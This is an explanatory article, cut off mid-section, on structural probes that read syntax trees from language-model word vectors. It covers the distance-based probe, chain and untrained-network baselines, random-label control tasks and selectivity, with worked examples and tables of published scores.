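# Control tasks and selectivity tests for structural probes of syntax

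## What a structural probe does and why its score is ambiguous

A structural probe tests whether a language model's internal vectors contain the grammatical structure of a sentence. It takes the vector that the model computes for each word, applies the same linear map to each one, and reads a parse tree off the distances between the resulting vectors. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method and recovered from the language model BERT roughly four fifths of the tree links in a set of newspaper sentences. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) followed the same procedure on 13 much larger models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

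People usually take a high score to mean that the model has learned syntax without being taught it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, state the inference that if the probe performs well on a model's representations, the model implicitly encodes syntax. But the probe itself learns from thousands of parse trees, and that training may account for some of the score.

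### Words as vectors, sentences as trees

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. BERT learns by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Its training doesn't include parse trees. The network represents every word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and recomputes that vector at each layer.

Older systems such as word2vec stored one vector per word type (distinct word form), so *bank* had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. BERT and ELMo compute a new vector for each word token (occurrence of a word), based on the rest of the sentence. Such a vector, taken from one layer, is called a contextual embedding. In BERT-large, it has 1,024 numbers.

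A dependency tree represents the syntax of a sentence as links between pairs of words. Each link joins a head to a word that modifies or completes it. In *The small cat chased mice*, the verb *chased* is the root, the one word without a head. *Cat* depends on it as subject and *mice* as object, while *the* and *small* depend on *cat*, so the five words have four links. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) requires a single root, exactly one head for every other word, and a unique path from the root to each word. A sentence of *n* words therefore has *n* − 1 links.

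A treebank is a collection of sentences with their trees. Annotators draw the trees by hand or correct a parser's output, and sometimes a program converts them from an older kind of annotation. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, whose sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*. Universal Dependencies, an open project, applies one annotation scheme across languages. Its November 2025 release has 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to its *Download UD treebanks* page. Linguists disagree about some of the conventions that trees follow, such as whether a preposition heads its phrase, so a tree is correct only under a particular scheme.

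*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a second, usually small, model that maps a trained model's internal representations to some property of interest. The experimenter freezes the original model, trains only the probe on annotated examples, and scores it on held-out examples. A part-of-speech probe predicts one label per word, but a syntax tree is harder to predict because it belongs to the whole sentence and there is no obvious way to write it as a label on a vector.

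### Turning a tree into distances

Hewitt and Manning got around this by replacing the tree with a table of distances. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *The* and *mice* are three apart, since the path runs from *the* to *cat* to *chased* to *mice*. The middle column below gives the tree distances for all ten pairs of the five words. The last column gives distances a mediocre probe might output for the same pairs, invented for illustration.

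| Pair | Tree distance | Probe output (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| the–small | 2 | 0.9 |
| the–cat | 1 | 1.2 |
| the–chased | 2 | 2.3 |
| the–mice | 3 | 3.1 |
| small–cat | 1 | 0.8 |
| small–chased | 2 | 1.9 |
| small–mice | 3 | 2.8 |
| cat–chased | 1 | 1.0 |
| cat–mice | 2 | 2.1 |
| chased–mice | 1 | 1.1 |

The middle column alone is enough to rebuild the tree, by linking the four pairs of words at distance 1: the–cat, small–cat, cat–chased and chased–mice.

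*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that, for every sentence, the distances between words determine the links in the parse tree and vice versa. Two words are at distance 1 exactly when a link joins them, so the distances determine the links. A tree has only one path between any two words, so counting the links along it gives their distance. The order of the distances alone would also determine the links, because linked pairs are always the closest. The distances don't show the direction of the links, which Hewitt and Manning recover with a second probe that predicts each word's depth below the root from the length of its transformed vector.

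If the distances between a model's word vectors matched the distances between words in the parse tree, the vectors would literally contain the tree. The raw vectors are unlikely to match this way because they also have to encode meaning, spelling and much else. The probe therefore searches for a linear map that makes the distances match.

### Fitting, decoding and scoring

Write $h_i$ for the contextual embedding of the *i*-th word, with $m$ numbers in it, and let $B$ be a matrix with $k$ rows and $m$ columns. The probe's predicted distance between words *i* and *j* is

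$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2,$$

which means: subtract one vector from the other, multiply by $B$, square the resulting $k$ numbers and add them up. The entries of $B$ are the probe's only parameters. The same $B$ serves every pair of words in every sentence, and there is a separate $B$ for each layer under study. When a model splits a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of the pieces.

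Training looks for the $B$ that makes predicted distances match tree distances across the treebank:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\, d_{\ell}(w_i,w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \Big|.$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the tree distance in sentence $\ell$ and $|s_\ell|$ is the sentence's length. The loss is the absolute error, divided by the squared length so that long sentences, which have far more word pairs, don't dominate the total. In the example, the ten errors add up to 2.4. The formula counts each pair in both orders, which gives 4.8, and dividing by 25 gives 0.192. Gradient descent then adjusts $B$ to reduce the total over all sentences.

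Hewitt and Manning squared the predicted distance because it worked better, and they left the reason open. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point to a geometric motivation that Coenen and colleagues offered later in 2019. In the example sentence, if each of the four links has its own axis and *chased* is at the origin, every other word can be placed by moving one unit along the axis of each link between it and *chased*. *The* and *mice* then differ by one unit on three axes, so their squared distance is 3, which matches their distance in the tree. The other nine pairs match too. Plain distance cannot do this in any number of dimensions. *Cat* is one link from each of *the*, *small* and *chased*, and those three are two links from one another. *Cat* would therefore have to lie exactly halfway between *the* and *small*, and also exactly halfway between *the* and *chased*, which would put *small*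 and *chased* at the same point instead of two units apart.

To get a tree out of imperfect predictions, the experimenter computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One standard method is to sort the pairs from closest to farthest and accept each in turn unless it would close a loop. With the invented figures, the accepted links are small–cat (0.8), the–small (0.9), cat–chased (1.0) and chased–mice (1.1), at which point the tree is complete because five words need four links. This method produces a tree from any set of distances, and for a five-word sentence, a tree drawn at random would get 40% of the links right on average.

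The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of correct links that appear in the decoded tree. Hewitt and Manning exclude punctuation. The probe above found three of the four correct links, a UUAS of 75%. It linked *the* to *small* instead of *cat*.

The other metric, distance Spearman (DSpr), skips the decoding and uses all the distances. Each word's score is the correlation between two rankings of the other words, one by their true distance from it and one by their predicted distance. In the example, the score is 0.63 for *the* and higher for every other word, with a sentence average of 0.84. Hewitt and Manning average the scores of sentences of the same length, then average the results across lengths from 5 to 50 words.

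### Several ways to earn the same score

The invented probe's tree (the–small, small–cat, cat–chased, chased–mice) simply links each word to the next. Someone who knows no English grammar could have drawn it, yet it scores 75%. Such a tree usually scores lower on English sentences, but the example shows that UUAS measures only how many links are correct, not how the probe got them right.

The explanation that made the method famous is that the embeddings encode the syntax tree. On this account, while learning to predict words, the network came to arrange its vectors so that words close in the tree are also close along certain directions. Training the probe would only find those directions, because the syntactic information was already in the embeddings.

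Another explanation is that the embeddings carry only cues that correlate with syntax, such as a word's identity, class (noun, verb, adjective) and position, and that training the probe turns those cues into trees. Suppose the vectors contain coordinates whose squared differences sum to the number of steps between two words in the sentence, plus one more coordinate that is +1 for determiners like *the*, −1 for adjectives and 0 for everything else. If $B$ keeps only these coordinates, the predicted distance is the number of steps plus the squared difference in class. In *the small cat chased mice*, *cat–chased* and *chased–mice* get 1, *small–cat* gets 1 + 1 = 2, *the–cat* gets 2 + 1 = 3, and *the–small* gets 1 + 4 = 5. The minimum spanning tree links the right four pairs, for a UUAS of 100%. The vectors don't encode the sentence's structure, but the probe still recovers the tree because training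 on the treebank selected a $B$ that combines position and class in this way.

The trick fails on *The cat near the dogs chased mice*, where the same map links *chased* to the adjacent *dogs*, although the cat did the chasing. Even where the map gets the links right, it gets many distances wrong. On the original sentence its DSpr is 0.67, lower than that of the probe with the misplaced link. Two metrics can therefore rank two probes in opposite orders, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that this happens with real probes.

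Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained the same kind of probe on BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They found that the probe was more likely to link two words the closer together they were in a sentence. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke UUAS down by type of grammatical relation. Probes reliably recovered links such as the one between a passive verb and its auxiliary, but did badly on links between a main clause and an adverbial clause. Most of the variation came from how far apart the linked words tend to be and how varied the heads of that relation are.

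This result could come from either a probe that relies on cues or a network that encodes trees but represents long links less faithfully than short ones, so it cannot distinguish the two on its own. Diego-Simón and colleagues also report that the probes find links far more accurately than a guess based on word order, so position alone does not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

In his explainer *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt calls the general mechanism the "probe confounder problem" and illustrates it with a toy language. The language has three classes of words, Q, R and S, but the representation under study has only two symbols, M and N, and doesn't distinguish R from S. If each word's identity also leaks into the representation, a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which words are R and which are S. It will then separate all three classes cleanly, even though the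 representation's symbols distinguish only two.

In a more extreme case, the probe only stores facts about word types. In newspaper text, *Wall* often attaches to *Street*. If part of every embedding identifies the word, training can set $B$ so that the types *Wall* and *Street* land close together, and likewise for any other pair that the treebank links often. The probe is then a lookup table of word pairs, stored as distances. Testing on new sentences does not expose this, because new sentences reuse words from training. It differs from the cue-based probe on words that never occurred in training, where a rule about adjectives and nouns can still apply but a table has no entry.

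These explanations can all be true at once, because UUAS is an average over many thousands of links. A probe could link determiners by lookup, adjectives by class and position, and distant subjects by using tree structure that the representations actually encode.

### Why an expressive probe proves little

Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors are a lossless encoding of the text, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task from them, given enough labelled examples.

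If an encoding is lossless, the words of the sentence and their order can in principle be recovered from its vectors. A parser works from the words in their order, so there is a function from the vectors to the parse tree. If the family of probes is rich enough to contain that function, and the treebank is large enough to identify it, training will find it. The score will be high, and it would be just as high for any other lossless encoding, including one designed without regard to grammar. Hewitt's explainer compares this to a camera. One can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes from this that the camera learned to recognise objects.

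The argument depends on both an expressive probe and data, and a structural probe falls well short on expressiveness. It cannot combine three words at once, apply a non-linear step before measuring distance, or use different rules for different pairs of words. But a full square $B$ for BERT-large has over a million entries, which leaves room for a good deal of rote learning, and Hewitt and Liang found considerable capacity for memorisation even in simple linear and bilinear probes. The argument therefore does not invalidate the structural probe, but it leaves open how much of a given score is due to the embeddings. Chen and Chin, writing seven years later, still treat this as a standard concern and design their experiment around it.

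### The strict claim

Hewitt and Manning anticipated the objection and replied that their probe was never meant to measure parsing ability. They agree that a deep network on top of the same vectors would almost certainly parse better. Their probe tests a narrower hypothesis. Each choice of the matrix $B$ defines a way to measure distance in the model's vector space, and the hypothesis is that one such measure, the same for all sentences, reproduces the tree distance between every pair of words. A parser only needs to find each word's head, but this hypothesis also requires *the* and *mice* to be three apart, though no grammatical relation holds between them. It is a claim about the geometry of the space, like the older observation that analogies between words appear as parallel offsets between their vectors.

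They also offer evidence that the probe cannot "learn to parse" from just any informative vectors. On ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe did not substantially outperform a baseline tree that links each word to the next. This evidence is limited because those vectors contain no information about word order, which would be the best cue for a probe that relies on cues.

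Hall Maudslay and colleagues are less convinced that the design sets the probe apart. In their view, a probe differs from a parser mainly in what the researcher wants from it. They note that the structural probe trains on the same gold trees as a parser, only converted into tables of distances, and that "they remain in the data". This seems right, and it limits Hewitt and Manning's defence. The probe's strictness restricts the form of the answer, which rules out many ways of cheating, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. A perfect match on all distances in all sentences would be very hard to explain by position and word class, but no probe comes near one, and those factors could explain part of an imperfect match. In his earlier explainer, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt claims only that a probe shows whether a model encodes something in a manner that this probe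 can extract, which is a stand-in for the question people began with.

Belinkov raises a separate concern that even if the vectors encode the tree, the network may not use it to predict words, because the probe is trained afterward and is not part of the network's computation.

The order of the tests follows these doubts. Baselines come first, since a UUAS of 80% means little until one knows what a network with random weights or a plain chain of words would score. Control tasks with random labels then measure how much a probe can memorize. The rank of $B$, the form of the probe and its training loss come next because they determine that capacity. Description length and estimates of information both replace accuracy with a count of bits. Description length includes the probe's own complexity in the count, while estimates of information measure what the embeddings add to the bare words. Invented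 words and specially built sentences then remove the cues that a probe could have memorized. Comparison with the model's own predictions comes last, because it is the only test that bears on whether the network uses the tree.

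## Choosing what to compare the score with

A baseline repeats the measurement with some of the information removed. A trained model's vectors might contain word order, word identity, neighbouring words and the tree itself. The information a baseline keeps determines which explanations of a high UUAS the comparison can rule out. Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines that contain features useful for parsing but cannot parse by themselves, and they chose four.

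### Four baselines and what each leaves in

The chain links each word to the next one. It uses only word order, with no vectors or training. On *The small cat chased mice*, it gets three of the four links right, as shown earlier, so even a perfect probe would beat it by only one link.

The chain scores lower on longer sentences, by an amount that depends on the annotation scheme. *The cat near the dogs chased mice* has six links. In Stanford Dependencies, which Hewitt and Manning used, *near* depends on *cat* and *dogs* on *near*, and the chain gets four links right. In Universal Dependencies, *near* depends on *dogs* and *dogs* on *cat*, and the chain gets three. Anyone who moves to a new treebank therefore has to recompute the chain's score.

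Diego-Simón and colleagues add a little random noise to the chain's distances and use purely random distances as a floor. A random tree over *n* words contains on average 2/*n* of the correct links, so the expected share falls from 40% for five words to 10% for twenty.

Context-free embeddings keep word identity but remove word order. ELMo's bottom layer, layer 0, builds each word's vector from its spelling alone. Two occurrences of *the* therefore get identical vectors, so any matrix *B* puts them at distance zero and the spanning tree always links them. In *the cat chased the mice*, this means one of the four links is wrong whatever the probe has learned.

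The distance-weighted average adds some context without any network. Each word's vector becomes a blend of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, with a word *d* steps away weighted in proportion to 1/2<sup>*d*</sup>. For *cat* in the five-word example, the blend is 40% *cat*, 20% each of *small* and *chased*, and 10% each of *the* and *mice*. Neighbouring words have similar blends. If the five original vectors are all equally unlike one another, every neighbouring pair ends up closer than any other pair, so the spanning tree over the blends is a chain linking each word to the next, even before any probe is trained. The weights ignore direction, so reversing the sentence leaves each word's vector unchanged.

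The untrained contextual network removes less than the other baselines, taking away only what ELMo's contextual layers learned from text. ELMo's upper layers are bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), recurrent networks that go through the sentence once in each direction and update a memory vector at every word. Hewitt and Manning kept the trained layer-0 vectors and passed them through one BiLSTM layer of ELMo's width with random weights. The output still contains information about word identity, neighbouring words and word order, though an arbitrary function has mixed it together.

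### The 2019 scores

Hewitt and Manning reported these results for the Penn Treebank test sentences in 2019. The last column gives the percentage of sentences in which their depth probe picked the right root.

| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr | Correct root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Distance-weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained BiLSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
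| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Almost half the links in this corpus join neighbouring words, so a method that ignores grammar can reach a UUAS of about 49 by linking each word to the next. Given only word identity, without context, the depth probe still picked the root more than half the time.

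The chain's score also limits how much of a probe's score a preference for neighbours can explain. The chain gets every link between neighbours right and no others, so those links are worth 48.9 points and longer links are worth the other 51.1. BERT-large scores 82.5, so its probe must have found at least 33.6 points' worth of longer links, or about two thirds of them. The same arithmetic gives at least 55% for ELMo layer 1 and 21% for the untrained BiLSTM.

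The chain does much better on some kinds of links than on others, which a single average doesn't show. According to Vigneaux and colleagues, at least nine in ten links between a verb and its particle (*give up*), or inside a fixed expression such as *as well as*, join adjacent words. The chain gets nearly all of these. For adverbial clauses, covering nine in ten links requires distances of up to 17 words. A probe's score on particles is therefore weak evidence even when it is close to perfect, and subtracting the chain's score for each relation would be fairer than subtracting 48.9 from the total.

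Newer models haven't changed the scores much. On the same treebank's development sentences, Vigneaux and colleagues got 81.5 for BERT-base, 78.8 for DeBERTa-v3, 78.3 for GPT-J, 77.6 for GPT-2 and 76.2 for ModernBERT. GPT-J scored about three points lower than BERT-base despite having 6 billion parameters.

### Can the probe learn to parse?

Hewitt and Manning argue that their probe can't "learn to parse" from just any informative vectors. Their evidence is that the probe didn't do substantially better than the chain when it was trained on ELMo layer 0 or on the distance-weighted average.

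Both baselines lack information a parser needs. Layer 0 has no word order, and the average can't distinguish left from right, which matters in English because *the* attaches to a noun on its right. A probe that fails on these vectors might be unable to parse, or the vectors might not contain enough information for any parser to succeed.

The untrained BiLSTM is the real test because its vectors contain the words, their order and their direction. The probe did learn something from these vectors, scoring 10.9 points above the chain, although only the layer-0 embeddings and the probe itself had been trained. Hewitt and Manning looked at the trees and found mostly simple deviations from the chain. In the running example, one such deviation would be linking *the* to *cat* instead of *small*, which is enough for a perfect score.

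A linear probe trained on a full treebank can turn scrambled context into a slightly better tree than the chain. With ELMo layer 1, it scores another 17.2 points higher, and that gain depends on ELMo's training.

The table supports a weaker conclusion for BERT because it doesn't include a BERT with random weights. BERT is a transformer, which mixes information between words through attention instead of the BiLSTM's running memory. The 22.7-point gap between BERT-large and the untrained BiLSTM therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of changing the architecture.

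### Why an untrained network scores so well

A random BiLSTM applies the same function to every sentence, so its vector for *cat* contains information about surrounding words such as *small* and *chased*, encoded in a consistent way. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn to extract that information. Researchers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they keep the network random and train only the final read-out.

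Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this explanation by training a probe on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% of them, then on 1%. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Instead of tree distances, it predicted part-of-speech tags (45 in total) and CCG supertags (1,327) for words in newspaper text. A CCG supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it, for example as a verb that needs an object on its right and a subject on its left.

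The table gives accuracy in percent. The "usual tag" column shows the result of giving each word its most common tag in the labelled data. The untrained column shows the better of two random BiLSTMs, and the trained column shows a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. Both columns use the better of the network's two contextual layers.

| Labelled data | Speech: usual tag | Speech: untrained | Speech: trained | CCG: usual tag | CCG: untrained | CCG: trained |
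|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the language model seems to improve part-of-speech tagging by only three points. With 1% of the data, it improves tagging by twenty points, and the untrained network does worse than the rule that ignores context. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe memorizes configurations of neighbouring words and their tags when it has many examples. With few examples, it has not seen most of the configurations in the test sentences.

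They checked this by using a probe to identify a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about a thousand fairly common words. The untrained networks did this better than any trained network. Training therefore discards some information about exactly which words are nearby, but makes grammatical categories much easier to read from the vectors.

The same argument applies to syntactic links, since a probe can memorize the link between *Wall* and *Street* as easily as it can memorize their tags. Hewitt and Manning trained only on the full treebank, the setting that most favours an untrained network, so the 17-point gap for ELMo could well be wider with less data. Rerunning the structural probe on 1% of the treebank, with both trained and untrained vectors, would be an easy way to find out. Description length, which later researchers also computed for ELMo with random weights, summarizes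 this kind of comparison in one number.

The same experiment shows why the untrained network must share the trained one's architecture. Zhang and Bowman also trained a language model that reads only from left to right. With all the labelled data, it scored 84.9 on CCG tags, slightly below the 85.4 of an untrained network that reads in both directions. Comparing these two scores would suggest that training on 63 million sentences taught the model nothing. GPT-style models also read only from left to right, so the appropriate comparison for GPT-2 is a GPT-2 with random weights.

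### Untrained networks in recent work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating the untrained baseline as a statistical test. The experimenter builds many copies of the network with fresh random weights, trains the same probe on each, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. The *p*-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one. The lowest possible value is about 0.01 with 100 copies, but one half with a single random network, as in the 2019 table. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for ELMo's 17-point lead, since Zhang and Bowman's two random networks never differed by much more than one point.

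*Dead Salmons* applied the test to BERT-base with part-of-speech tags, 500 sentences and 100 random copies. BERT did well compared with guessing the most common tag, but only its middle layers were significantly better than its random copies, and by a much smaller margin. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman, whose trained models did far better than untrained ones with a similar number of sentences. The two studies used different networks, corpora and probes, and any of these could explain the difference. *Dead Salmons* also warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is already present in the word embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers.

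The random baseline also depends on which weights are randomized. In another experiment, the same paper kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomized only the layers above them. When predicting a place's coordinates from its name, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Random layers can thus destroy information as well as mix it. A trained layer that beats its random counterpart may still be no better than the embeddings, so it is safer to report comparisons with both. For trees, the random layer raised the score from 26.8 to 59.8 in the 2019 table, because a tree depends on context more than a city's location does.

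Structural-probe studies have been slower to include an untrained network as a baseline. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare their probes with noisy chains, random distances and the model's raw vectors, but not with an untrained network. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) keeps the trained vectors but changes the target, training a second probe to predict distances between static word vectors. Outside syntax, *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses a copy of a large model with random weights to check a probe for dependencies between an agent's actions.

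Vigneaux and colleagues include no untrained network either, but they do include a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its best UUAS was 9.3, against 81.5 for BERT-base. Because this baseline keeps the training and removes only the word order, the comparison shows whether statistics about which words occur together are enough, and evidently they aren't. But 9.3 is about what a random tree would get on a twenty-word sentence, and far below the 26.8 that ELMo's context-free vectors reached. A model trained on shuffled text should still distinguish one word from another, so the score is suspiciously low, and it would be worth knowing why before treating it as a floor.

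### What a gap over an untrained network proves

Suppose the trained model scores 17 points higher than many untrained copies with the same architecture. The probe, the treebank and the network's design are the same on both sides, so the difference must come from what the network learned from text. The probe alone therefore cannot explain the trained model's score.

A trained network can outscore an untrained one without having learned trees. Knowing the grammatical classes of the surrounding words makes it easier to predict a missing word, so training pushes a network to make those classes explicit. A single direction in the trained network's vectors may then separate nouns from verbs, and a linear probe can use it directly, whereas with an untrained network's vectors the probe has to learn almost word by word that *cat* and *dog* behave alike. Grammatical class and word position are all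 the probe needs to produce the cue-based trees described earlier.

Zhang and Bowman's results show this effect in isolation. Their trained models scored twenty points higher than untrained ones on part-of-speech tagging, a task that involves no trees. Comparing ELMo with an untrained baseline can't show how much of its 17-point gain on tree distances comes from better tags, because training would improve both tags and trees. That would require a baseline that already has clean tags and positions, or test sentences on which tags and positions give the wrong answer.

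A small gap between trained and untrained vectors is just as ambiguous. Zhang and Bowman found a gap of three points on the full data but twenty on the smallest sample, so a small gap may only mean that the probe had enough examples to make up for what the untrained vectors lacked.

Chen and Chin avoid some of these problems by making the comparison within each trained model. They use triples of questions such as *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?*, in which the tree distance between the embedded subject and its verb is always one. The same probe, without further training, gives different distances for the three versions. They argue that the differences must come from the vectors, since the target the probe learned from is the same in all three.

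## Building a random-label control task

Unlike an untrained baseline, which changes the vectors, a control task keeps the vectors and replaces the grammatical labels with random ones. The experimenter then trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. No language model can have learned these labels from text, so the probe can only get them right by memorizing its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed this for probes that tag each word or identify its head. They did not build a version for structural probes, and a fair one is hard to design.

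### One random label per word type

A control task assigns each word type a random label and uses it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can then do well on new sentences, but only by memorizing each word's label. If each occurrence of *cat* got its own random label, the training labels would not help predict the test labels, and every probe would score at chance.

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has five steps:

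1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, independently of the others, from the 45 tags of the real task.
3. Relabel every token in the training and test sentences with its type's tag, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same family, with the same settings and the same vectors, on the relabelled training sentences.
5. Score it on the relabelled test sentences.

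The control task must have the same possible outputs as the real task, because guessing among three labels is easier than guessing among 45. Hewitt and Liang also drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the treebank, though they don't consider the exact distribution crucial. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method for MasakhaPOS, a tagged dataset of African languages, and gives each distinct word a random tag.

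Predicting a word's head needs a different kind of label, because the output is a position in the sentence, and a fixed position such as the ninth word doesn't exist in shorter sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore used three rules that work at any length: attach the word to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. They assigned each word type one of the three at random.

Suppose the random draw attaches *the* and *chased* to the first word of the sentence, *cat* to the last, and *small* and *mice* to themselves. The correct answers are then positions 1, 2, 5, 1 and 5 for *The small cat chased mice*, and 1, 1, 1 and 4 for *Mice chased the cat*. To answer correctly, the probe has to identify each word's type from its vector, retrieve the rule for that type, and find the right position.

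Even a perfect memorizer will miss some answers, because some test words never occur in the training sentences. The accuracy ceiling is the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus the share whose type did not but whose label is guessed correctly. If 95% of test tokens have a type seen in training and a guess among the three attachment rules is right a third of the time, the ceiling is about 96.7%.

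Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity does well on grammar and badly on random labels, so memorization is a less likely explanation of its grammar score.

### How much the probes on ELMo memorized

Hewitt and Liang ran both controls on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank. Their linear probe scores each tag with a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector. The bilinear probe, used for heads, scores a pair of words by multiplying one vector by a matrix and the result by the other vector. MLP-1 is a neural network with one hidden layer, which had 1,000 units by default. The table gives accuracy in percent at the default settings.

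| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points at part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points at recalling random tags. Its advantage on real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo stores part-of-speech information in a form that a linear probe can't reach. Its lead over the bilinear probe at predicting heads was larger, at 3.3 points, but it learned the random attachments slightly better than the English ones.

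Hewitt and Liang write that the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 16.7 without regularization, but their table gives 6.6 (89.0 minus 82.4). The 16.7 figure is for a bilinear probe trained with dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the input during training.

The difference matters for structural probes because the bilinear probe is their closest relative in the experiment. Expanding the structural probe's distance gives

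$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2+\lVert Bh_j\rVert^2-2\,(Bh_i)^\top(Bh_j),$$

and the last term is a bilinear score for the two words. A bilinear probe with no hidden layer learned random attachments with 82.4% accuracy, so a structural probe's simple form doesn't guarantee that it can't memorize. The figure doesn't carry over directly, though, because a structural probe uses a more restricted matrix and has to fit distances.

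Selectivity measures how much a probe could have memorized, and the probe may have memorized less. A neural probe that scores 93.0 on random attachments might still have relied on real syntax to predict real heads. To look for signs of this difference, Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten neural ones. The neural probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns that modify other nouns. But they often tagged the *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun, an error that the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the neural probes detected a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combined them into a distinction that wasn't already in ELMo's representations.

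### Layers and the untrained network

Hewitt and Liang then kept the probes fixed and compared vectors from ELMo's two contextual layers with those from the untrained BiLSTM described earlier. The table gives results for the linear probe on tags and the bilinear probe on heads. The control figures are accuracy on the real task minus selectivity. The head figures for ELMo layer 1 differ slightly from those above, as they do in the original paper.

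| Vectors | Tags | Tag control | Selectivity | Heads | Head control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

Several earlier studies had found that layer 1 is better for tagging than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because layer 1 is closer to the input words, so a probe can identify each word more easily, and knowing the word helps a lot with its tag. Layer 2 scores 0.6 points lower on tagging but is 5.4 points more selective. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt says that this result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, and only reopens the question of whether layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

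Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained network. A linear probe tags parts of speech only 0.3 points better from layer 2 than from the untrained vectors, and a neural probe does 0.1 points worse, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that layer 2 learned anything about parts of speech. However, the linear probe's control accuracy is 10.5 points lower on layer 2, which means it gets nearly the same tagging score from vectors that make individual words harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the linear probe must be using properties that ELMo acquired in training.

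On heads, by contrast, most of the gain in selectivity comes from better accuracy on the real task. Selectivity is 11.0 points higher on ELMo layer 1 than on the untrained vectors, where it is negative. Better accuracy on real heads accounts for 9.8 of those points, and worse memorization for only 1.2, so training ELMo left the random attachments about as easy to learn. With a neural probe, the untrained vectors gave a selectivity of −9.0, the lowest in the study. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective than layer 1 for every probe on both tasks, but the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.2 on layer 2 and 6.7 on layer 1.

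Because selectivity can rise for either reason, anyone who reports it should report both accuracies as well.

### Controls for phrases and pairs of words

A structural probe makes predictions about pairs of words, and the closest published controls for pairs come from work on constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. In *The small cat chased mice*, the noun phrase *the small cat* and the verb phrase *chased mice* together make up the sentence.

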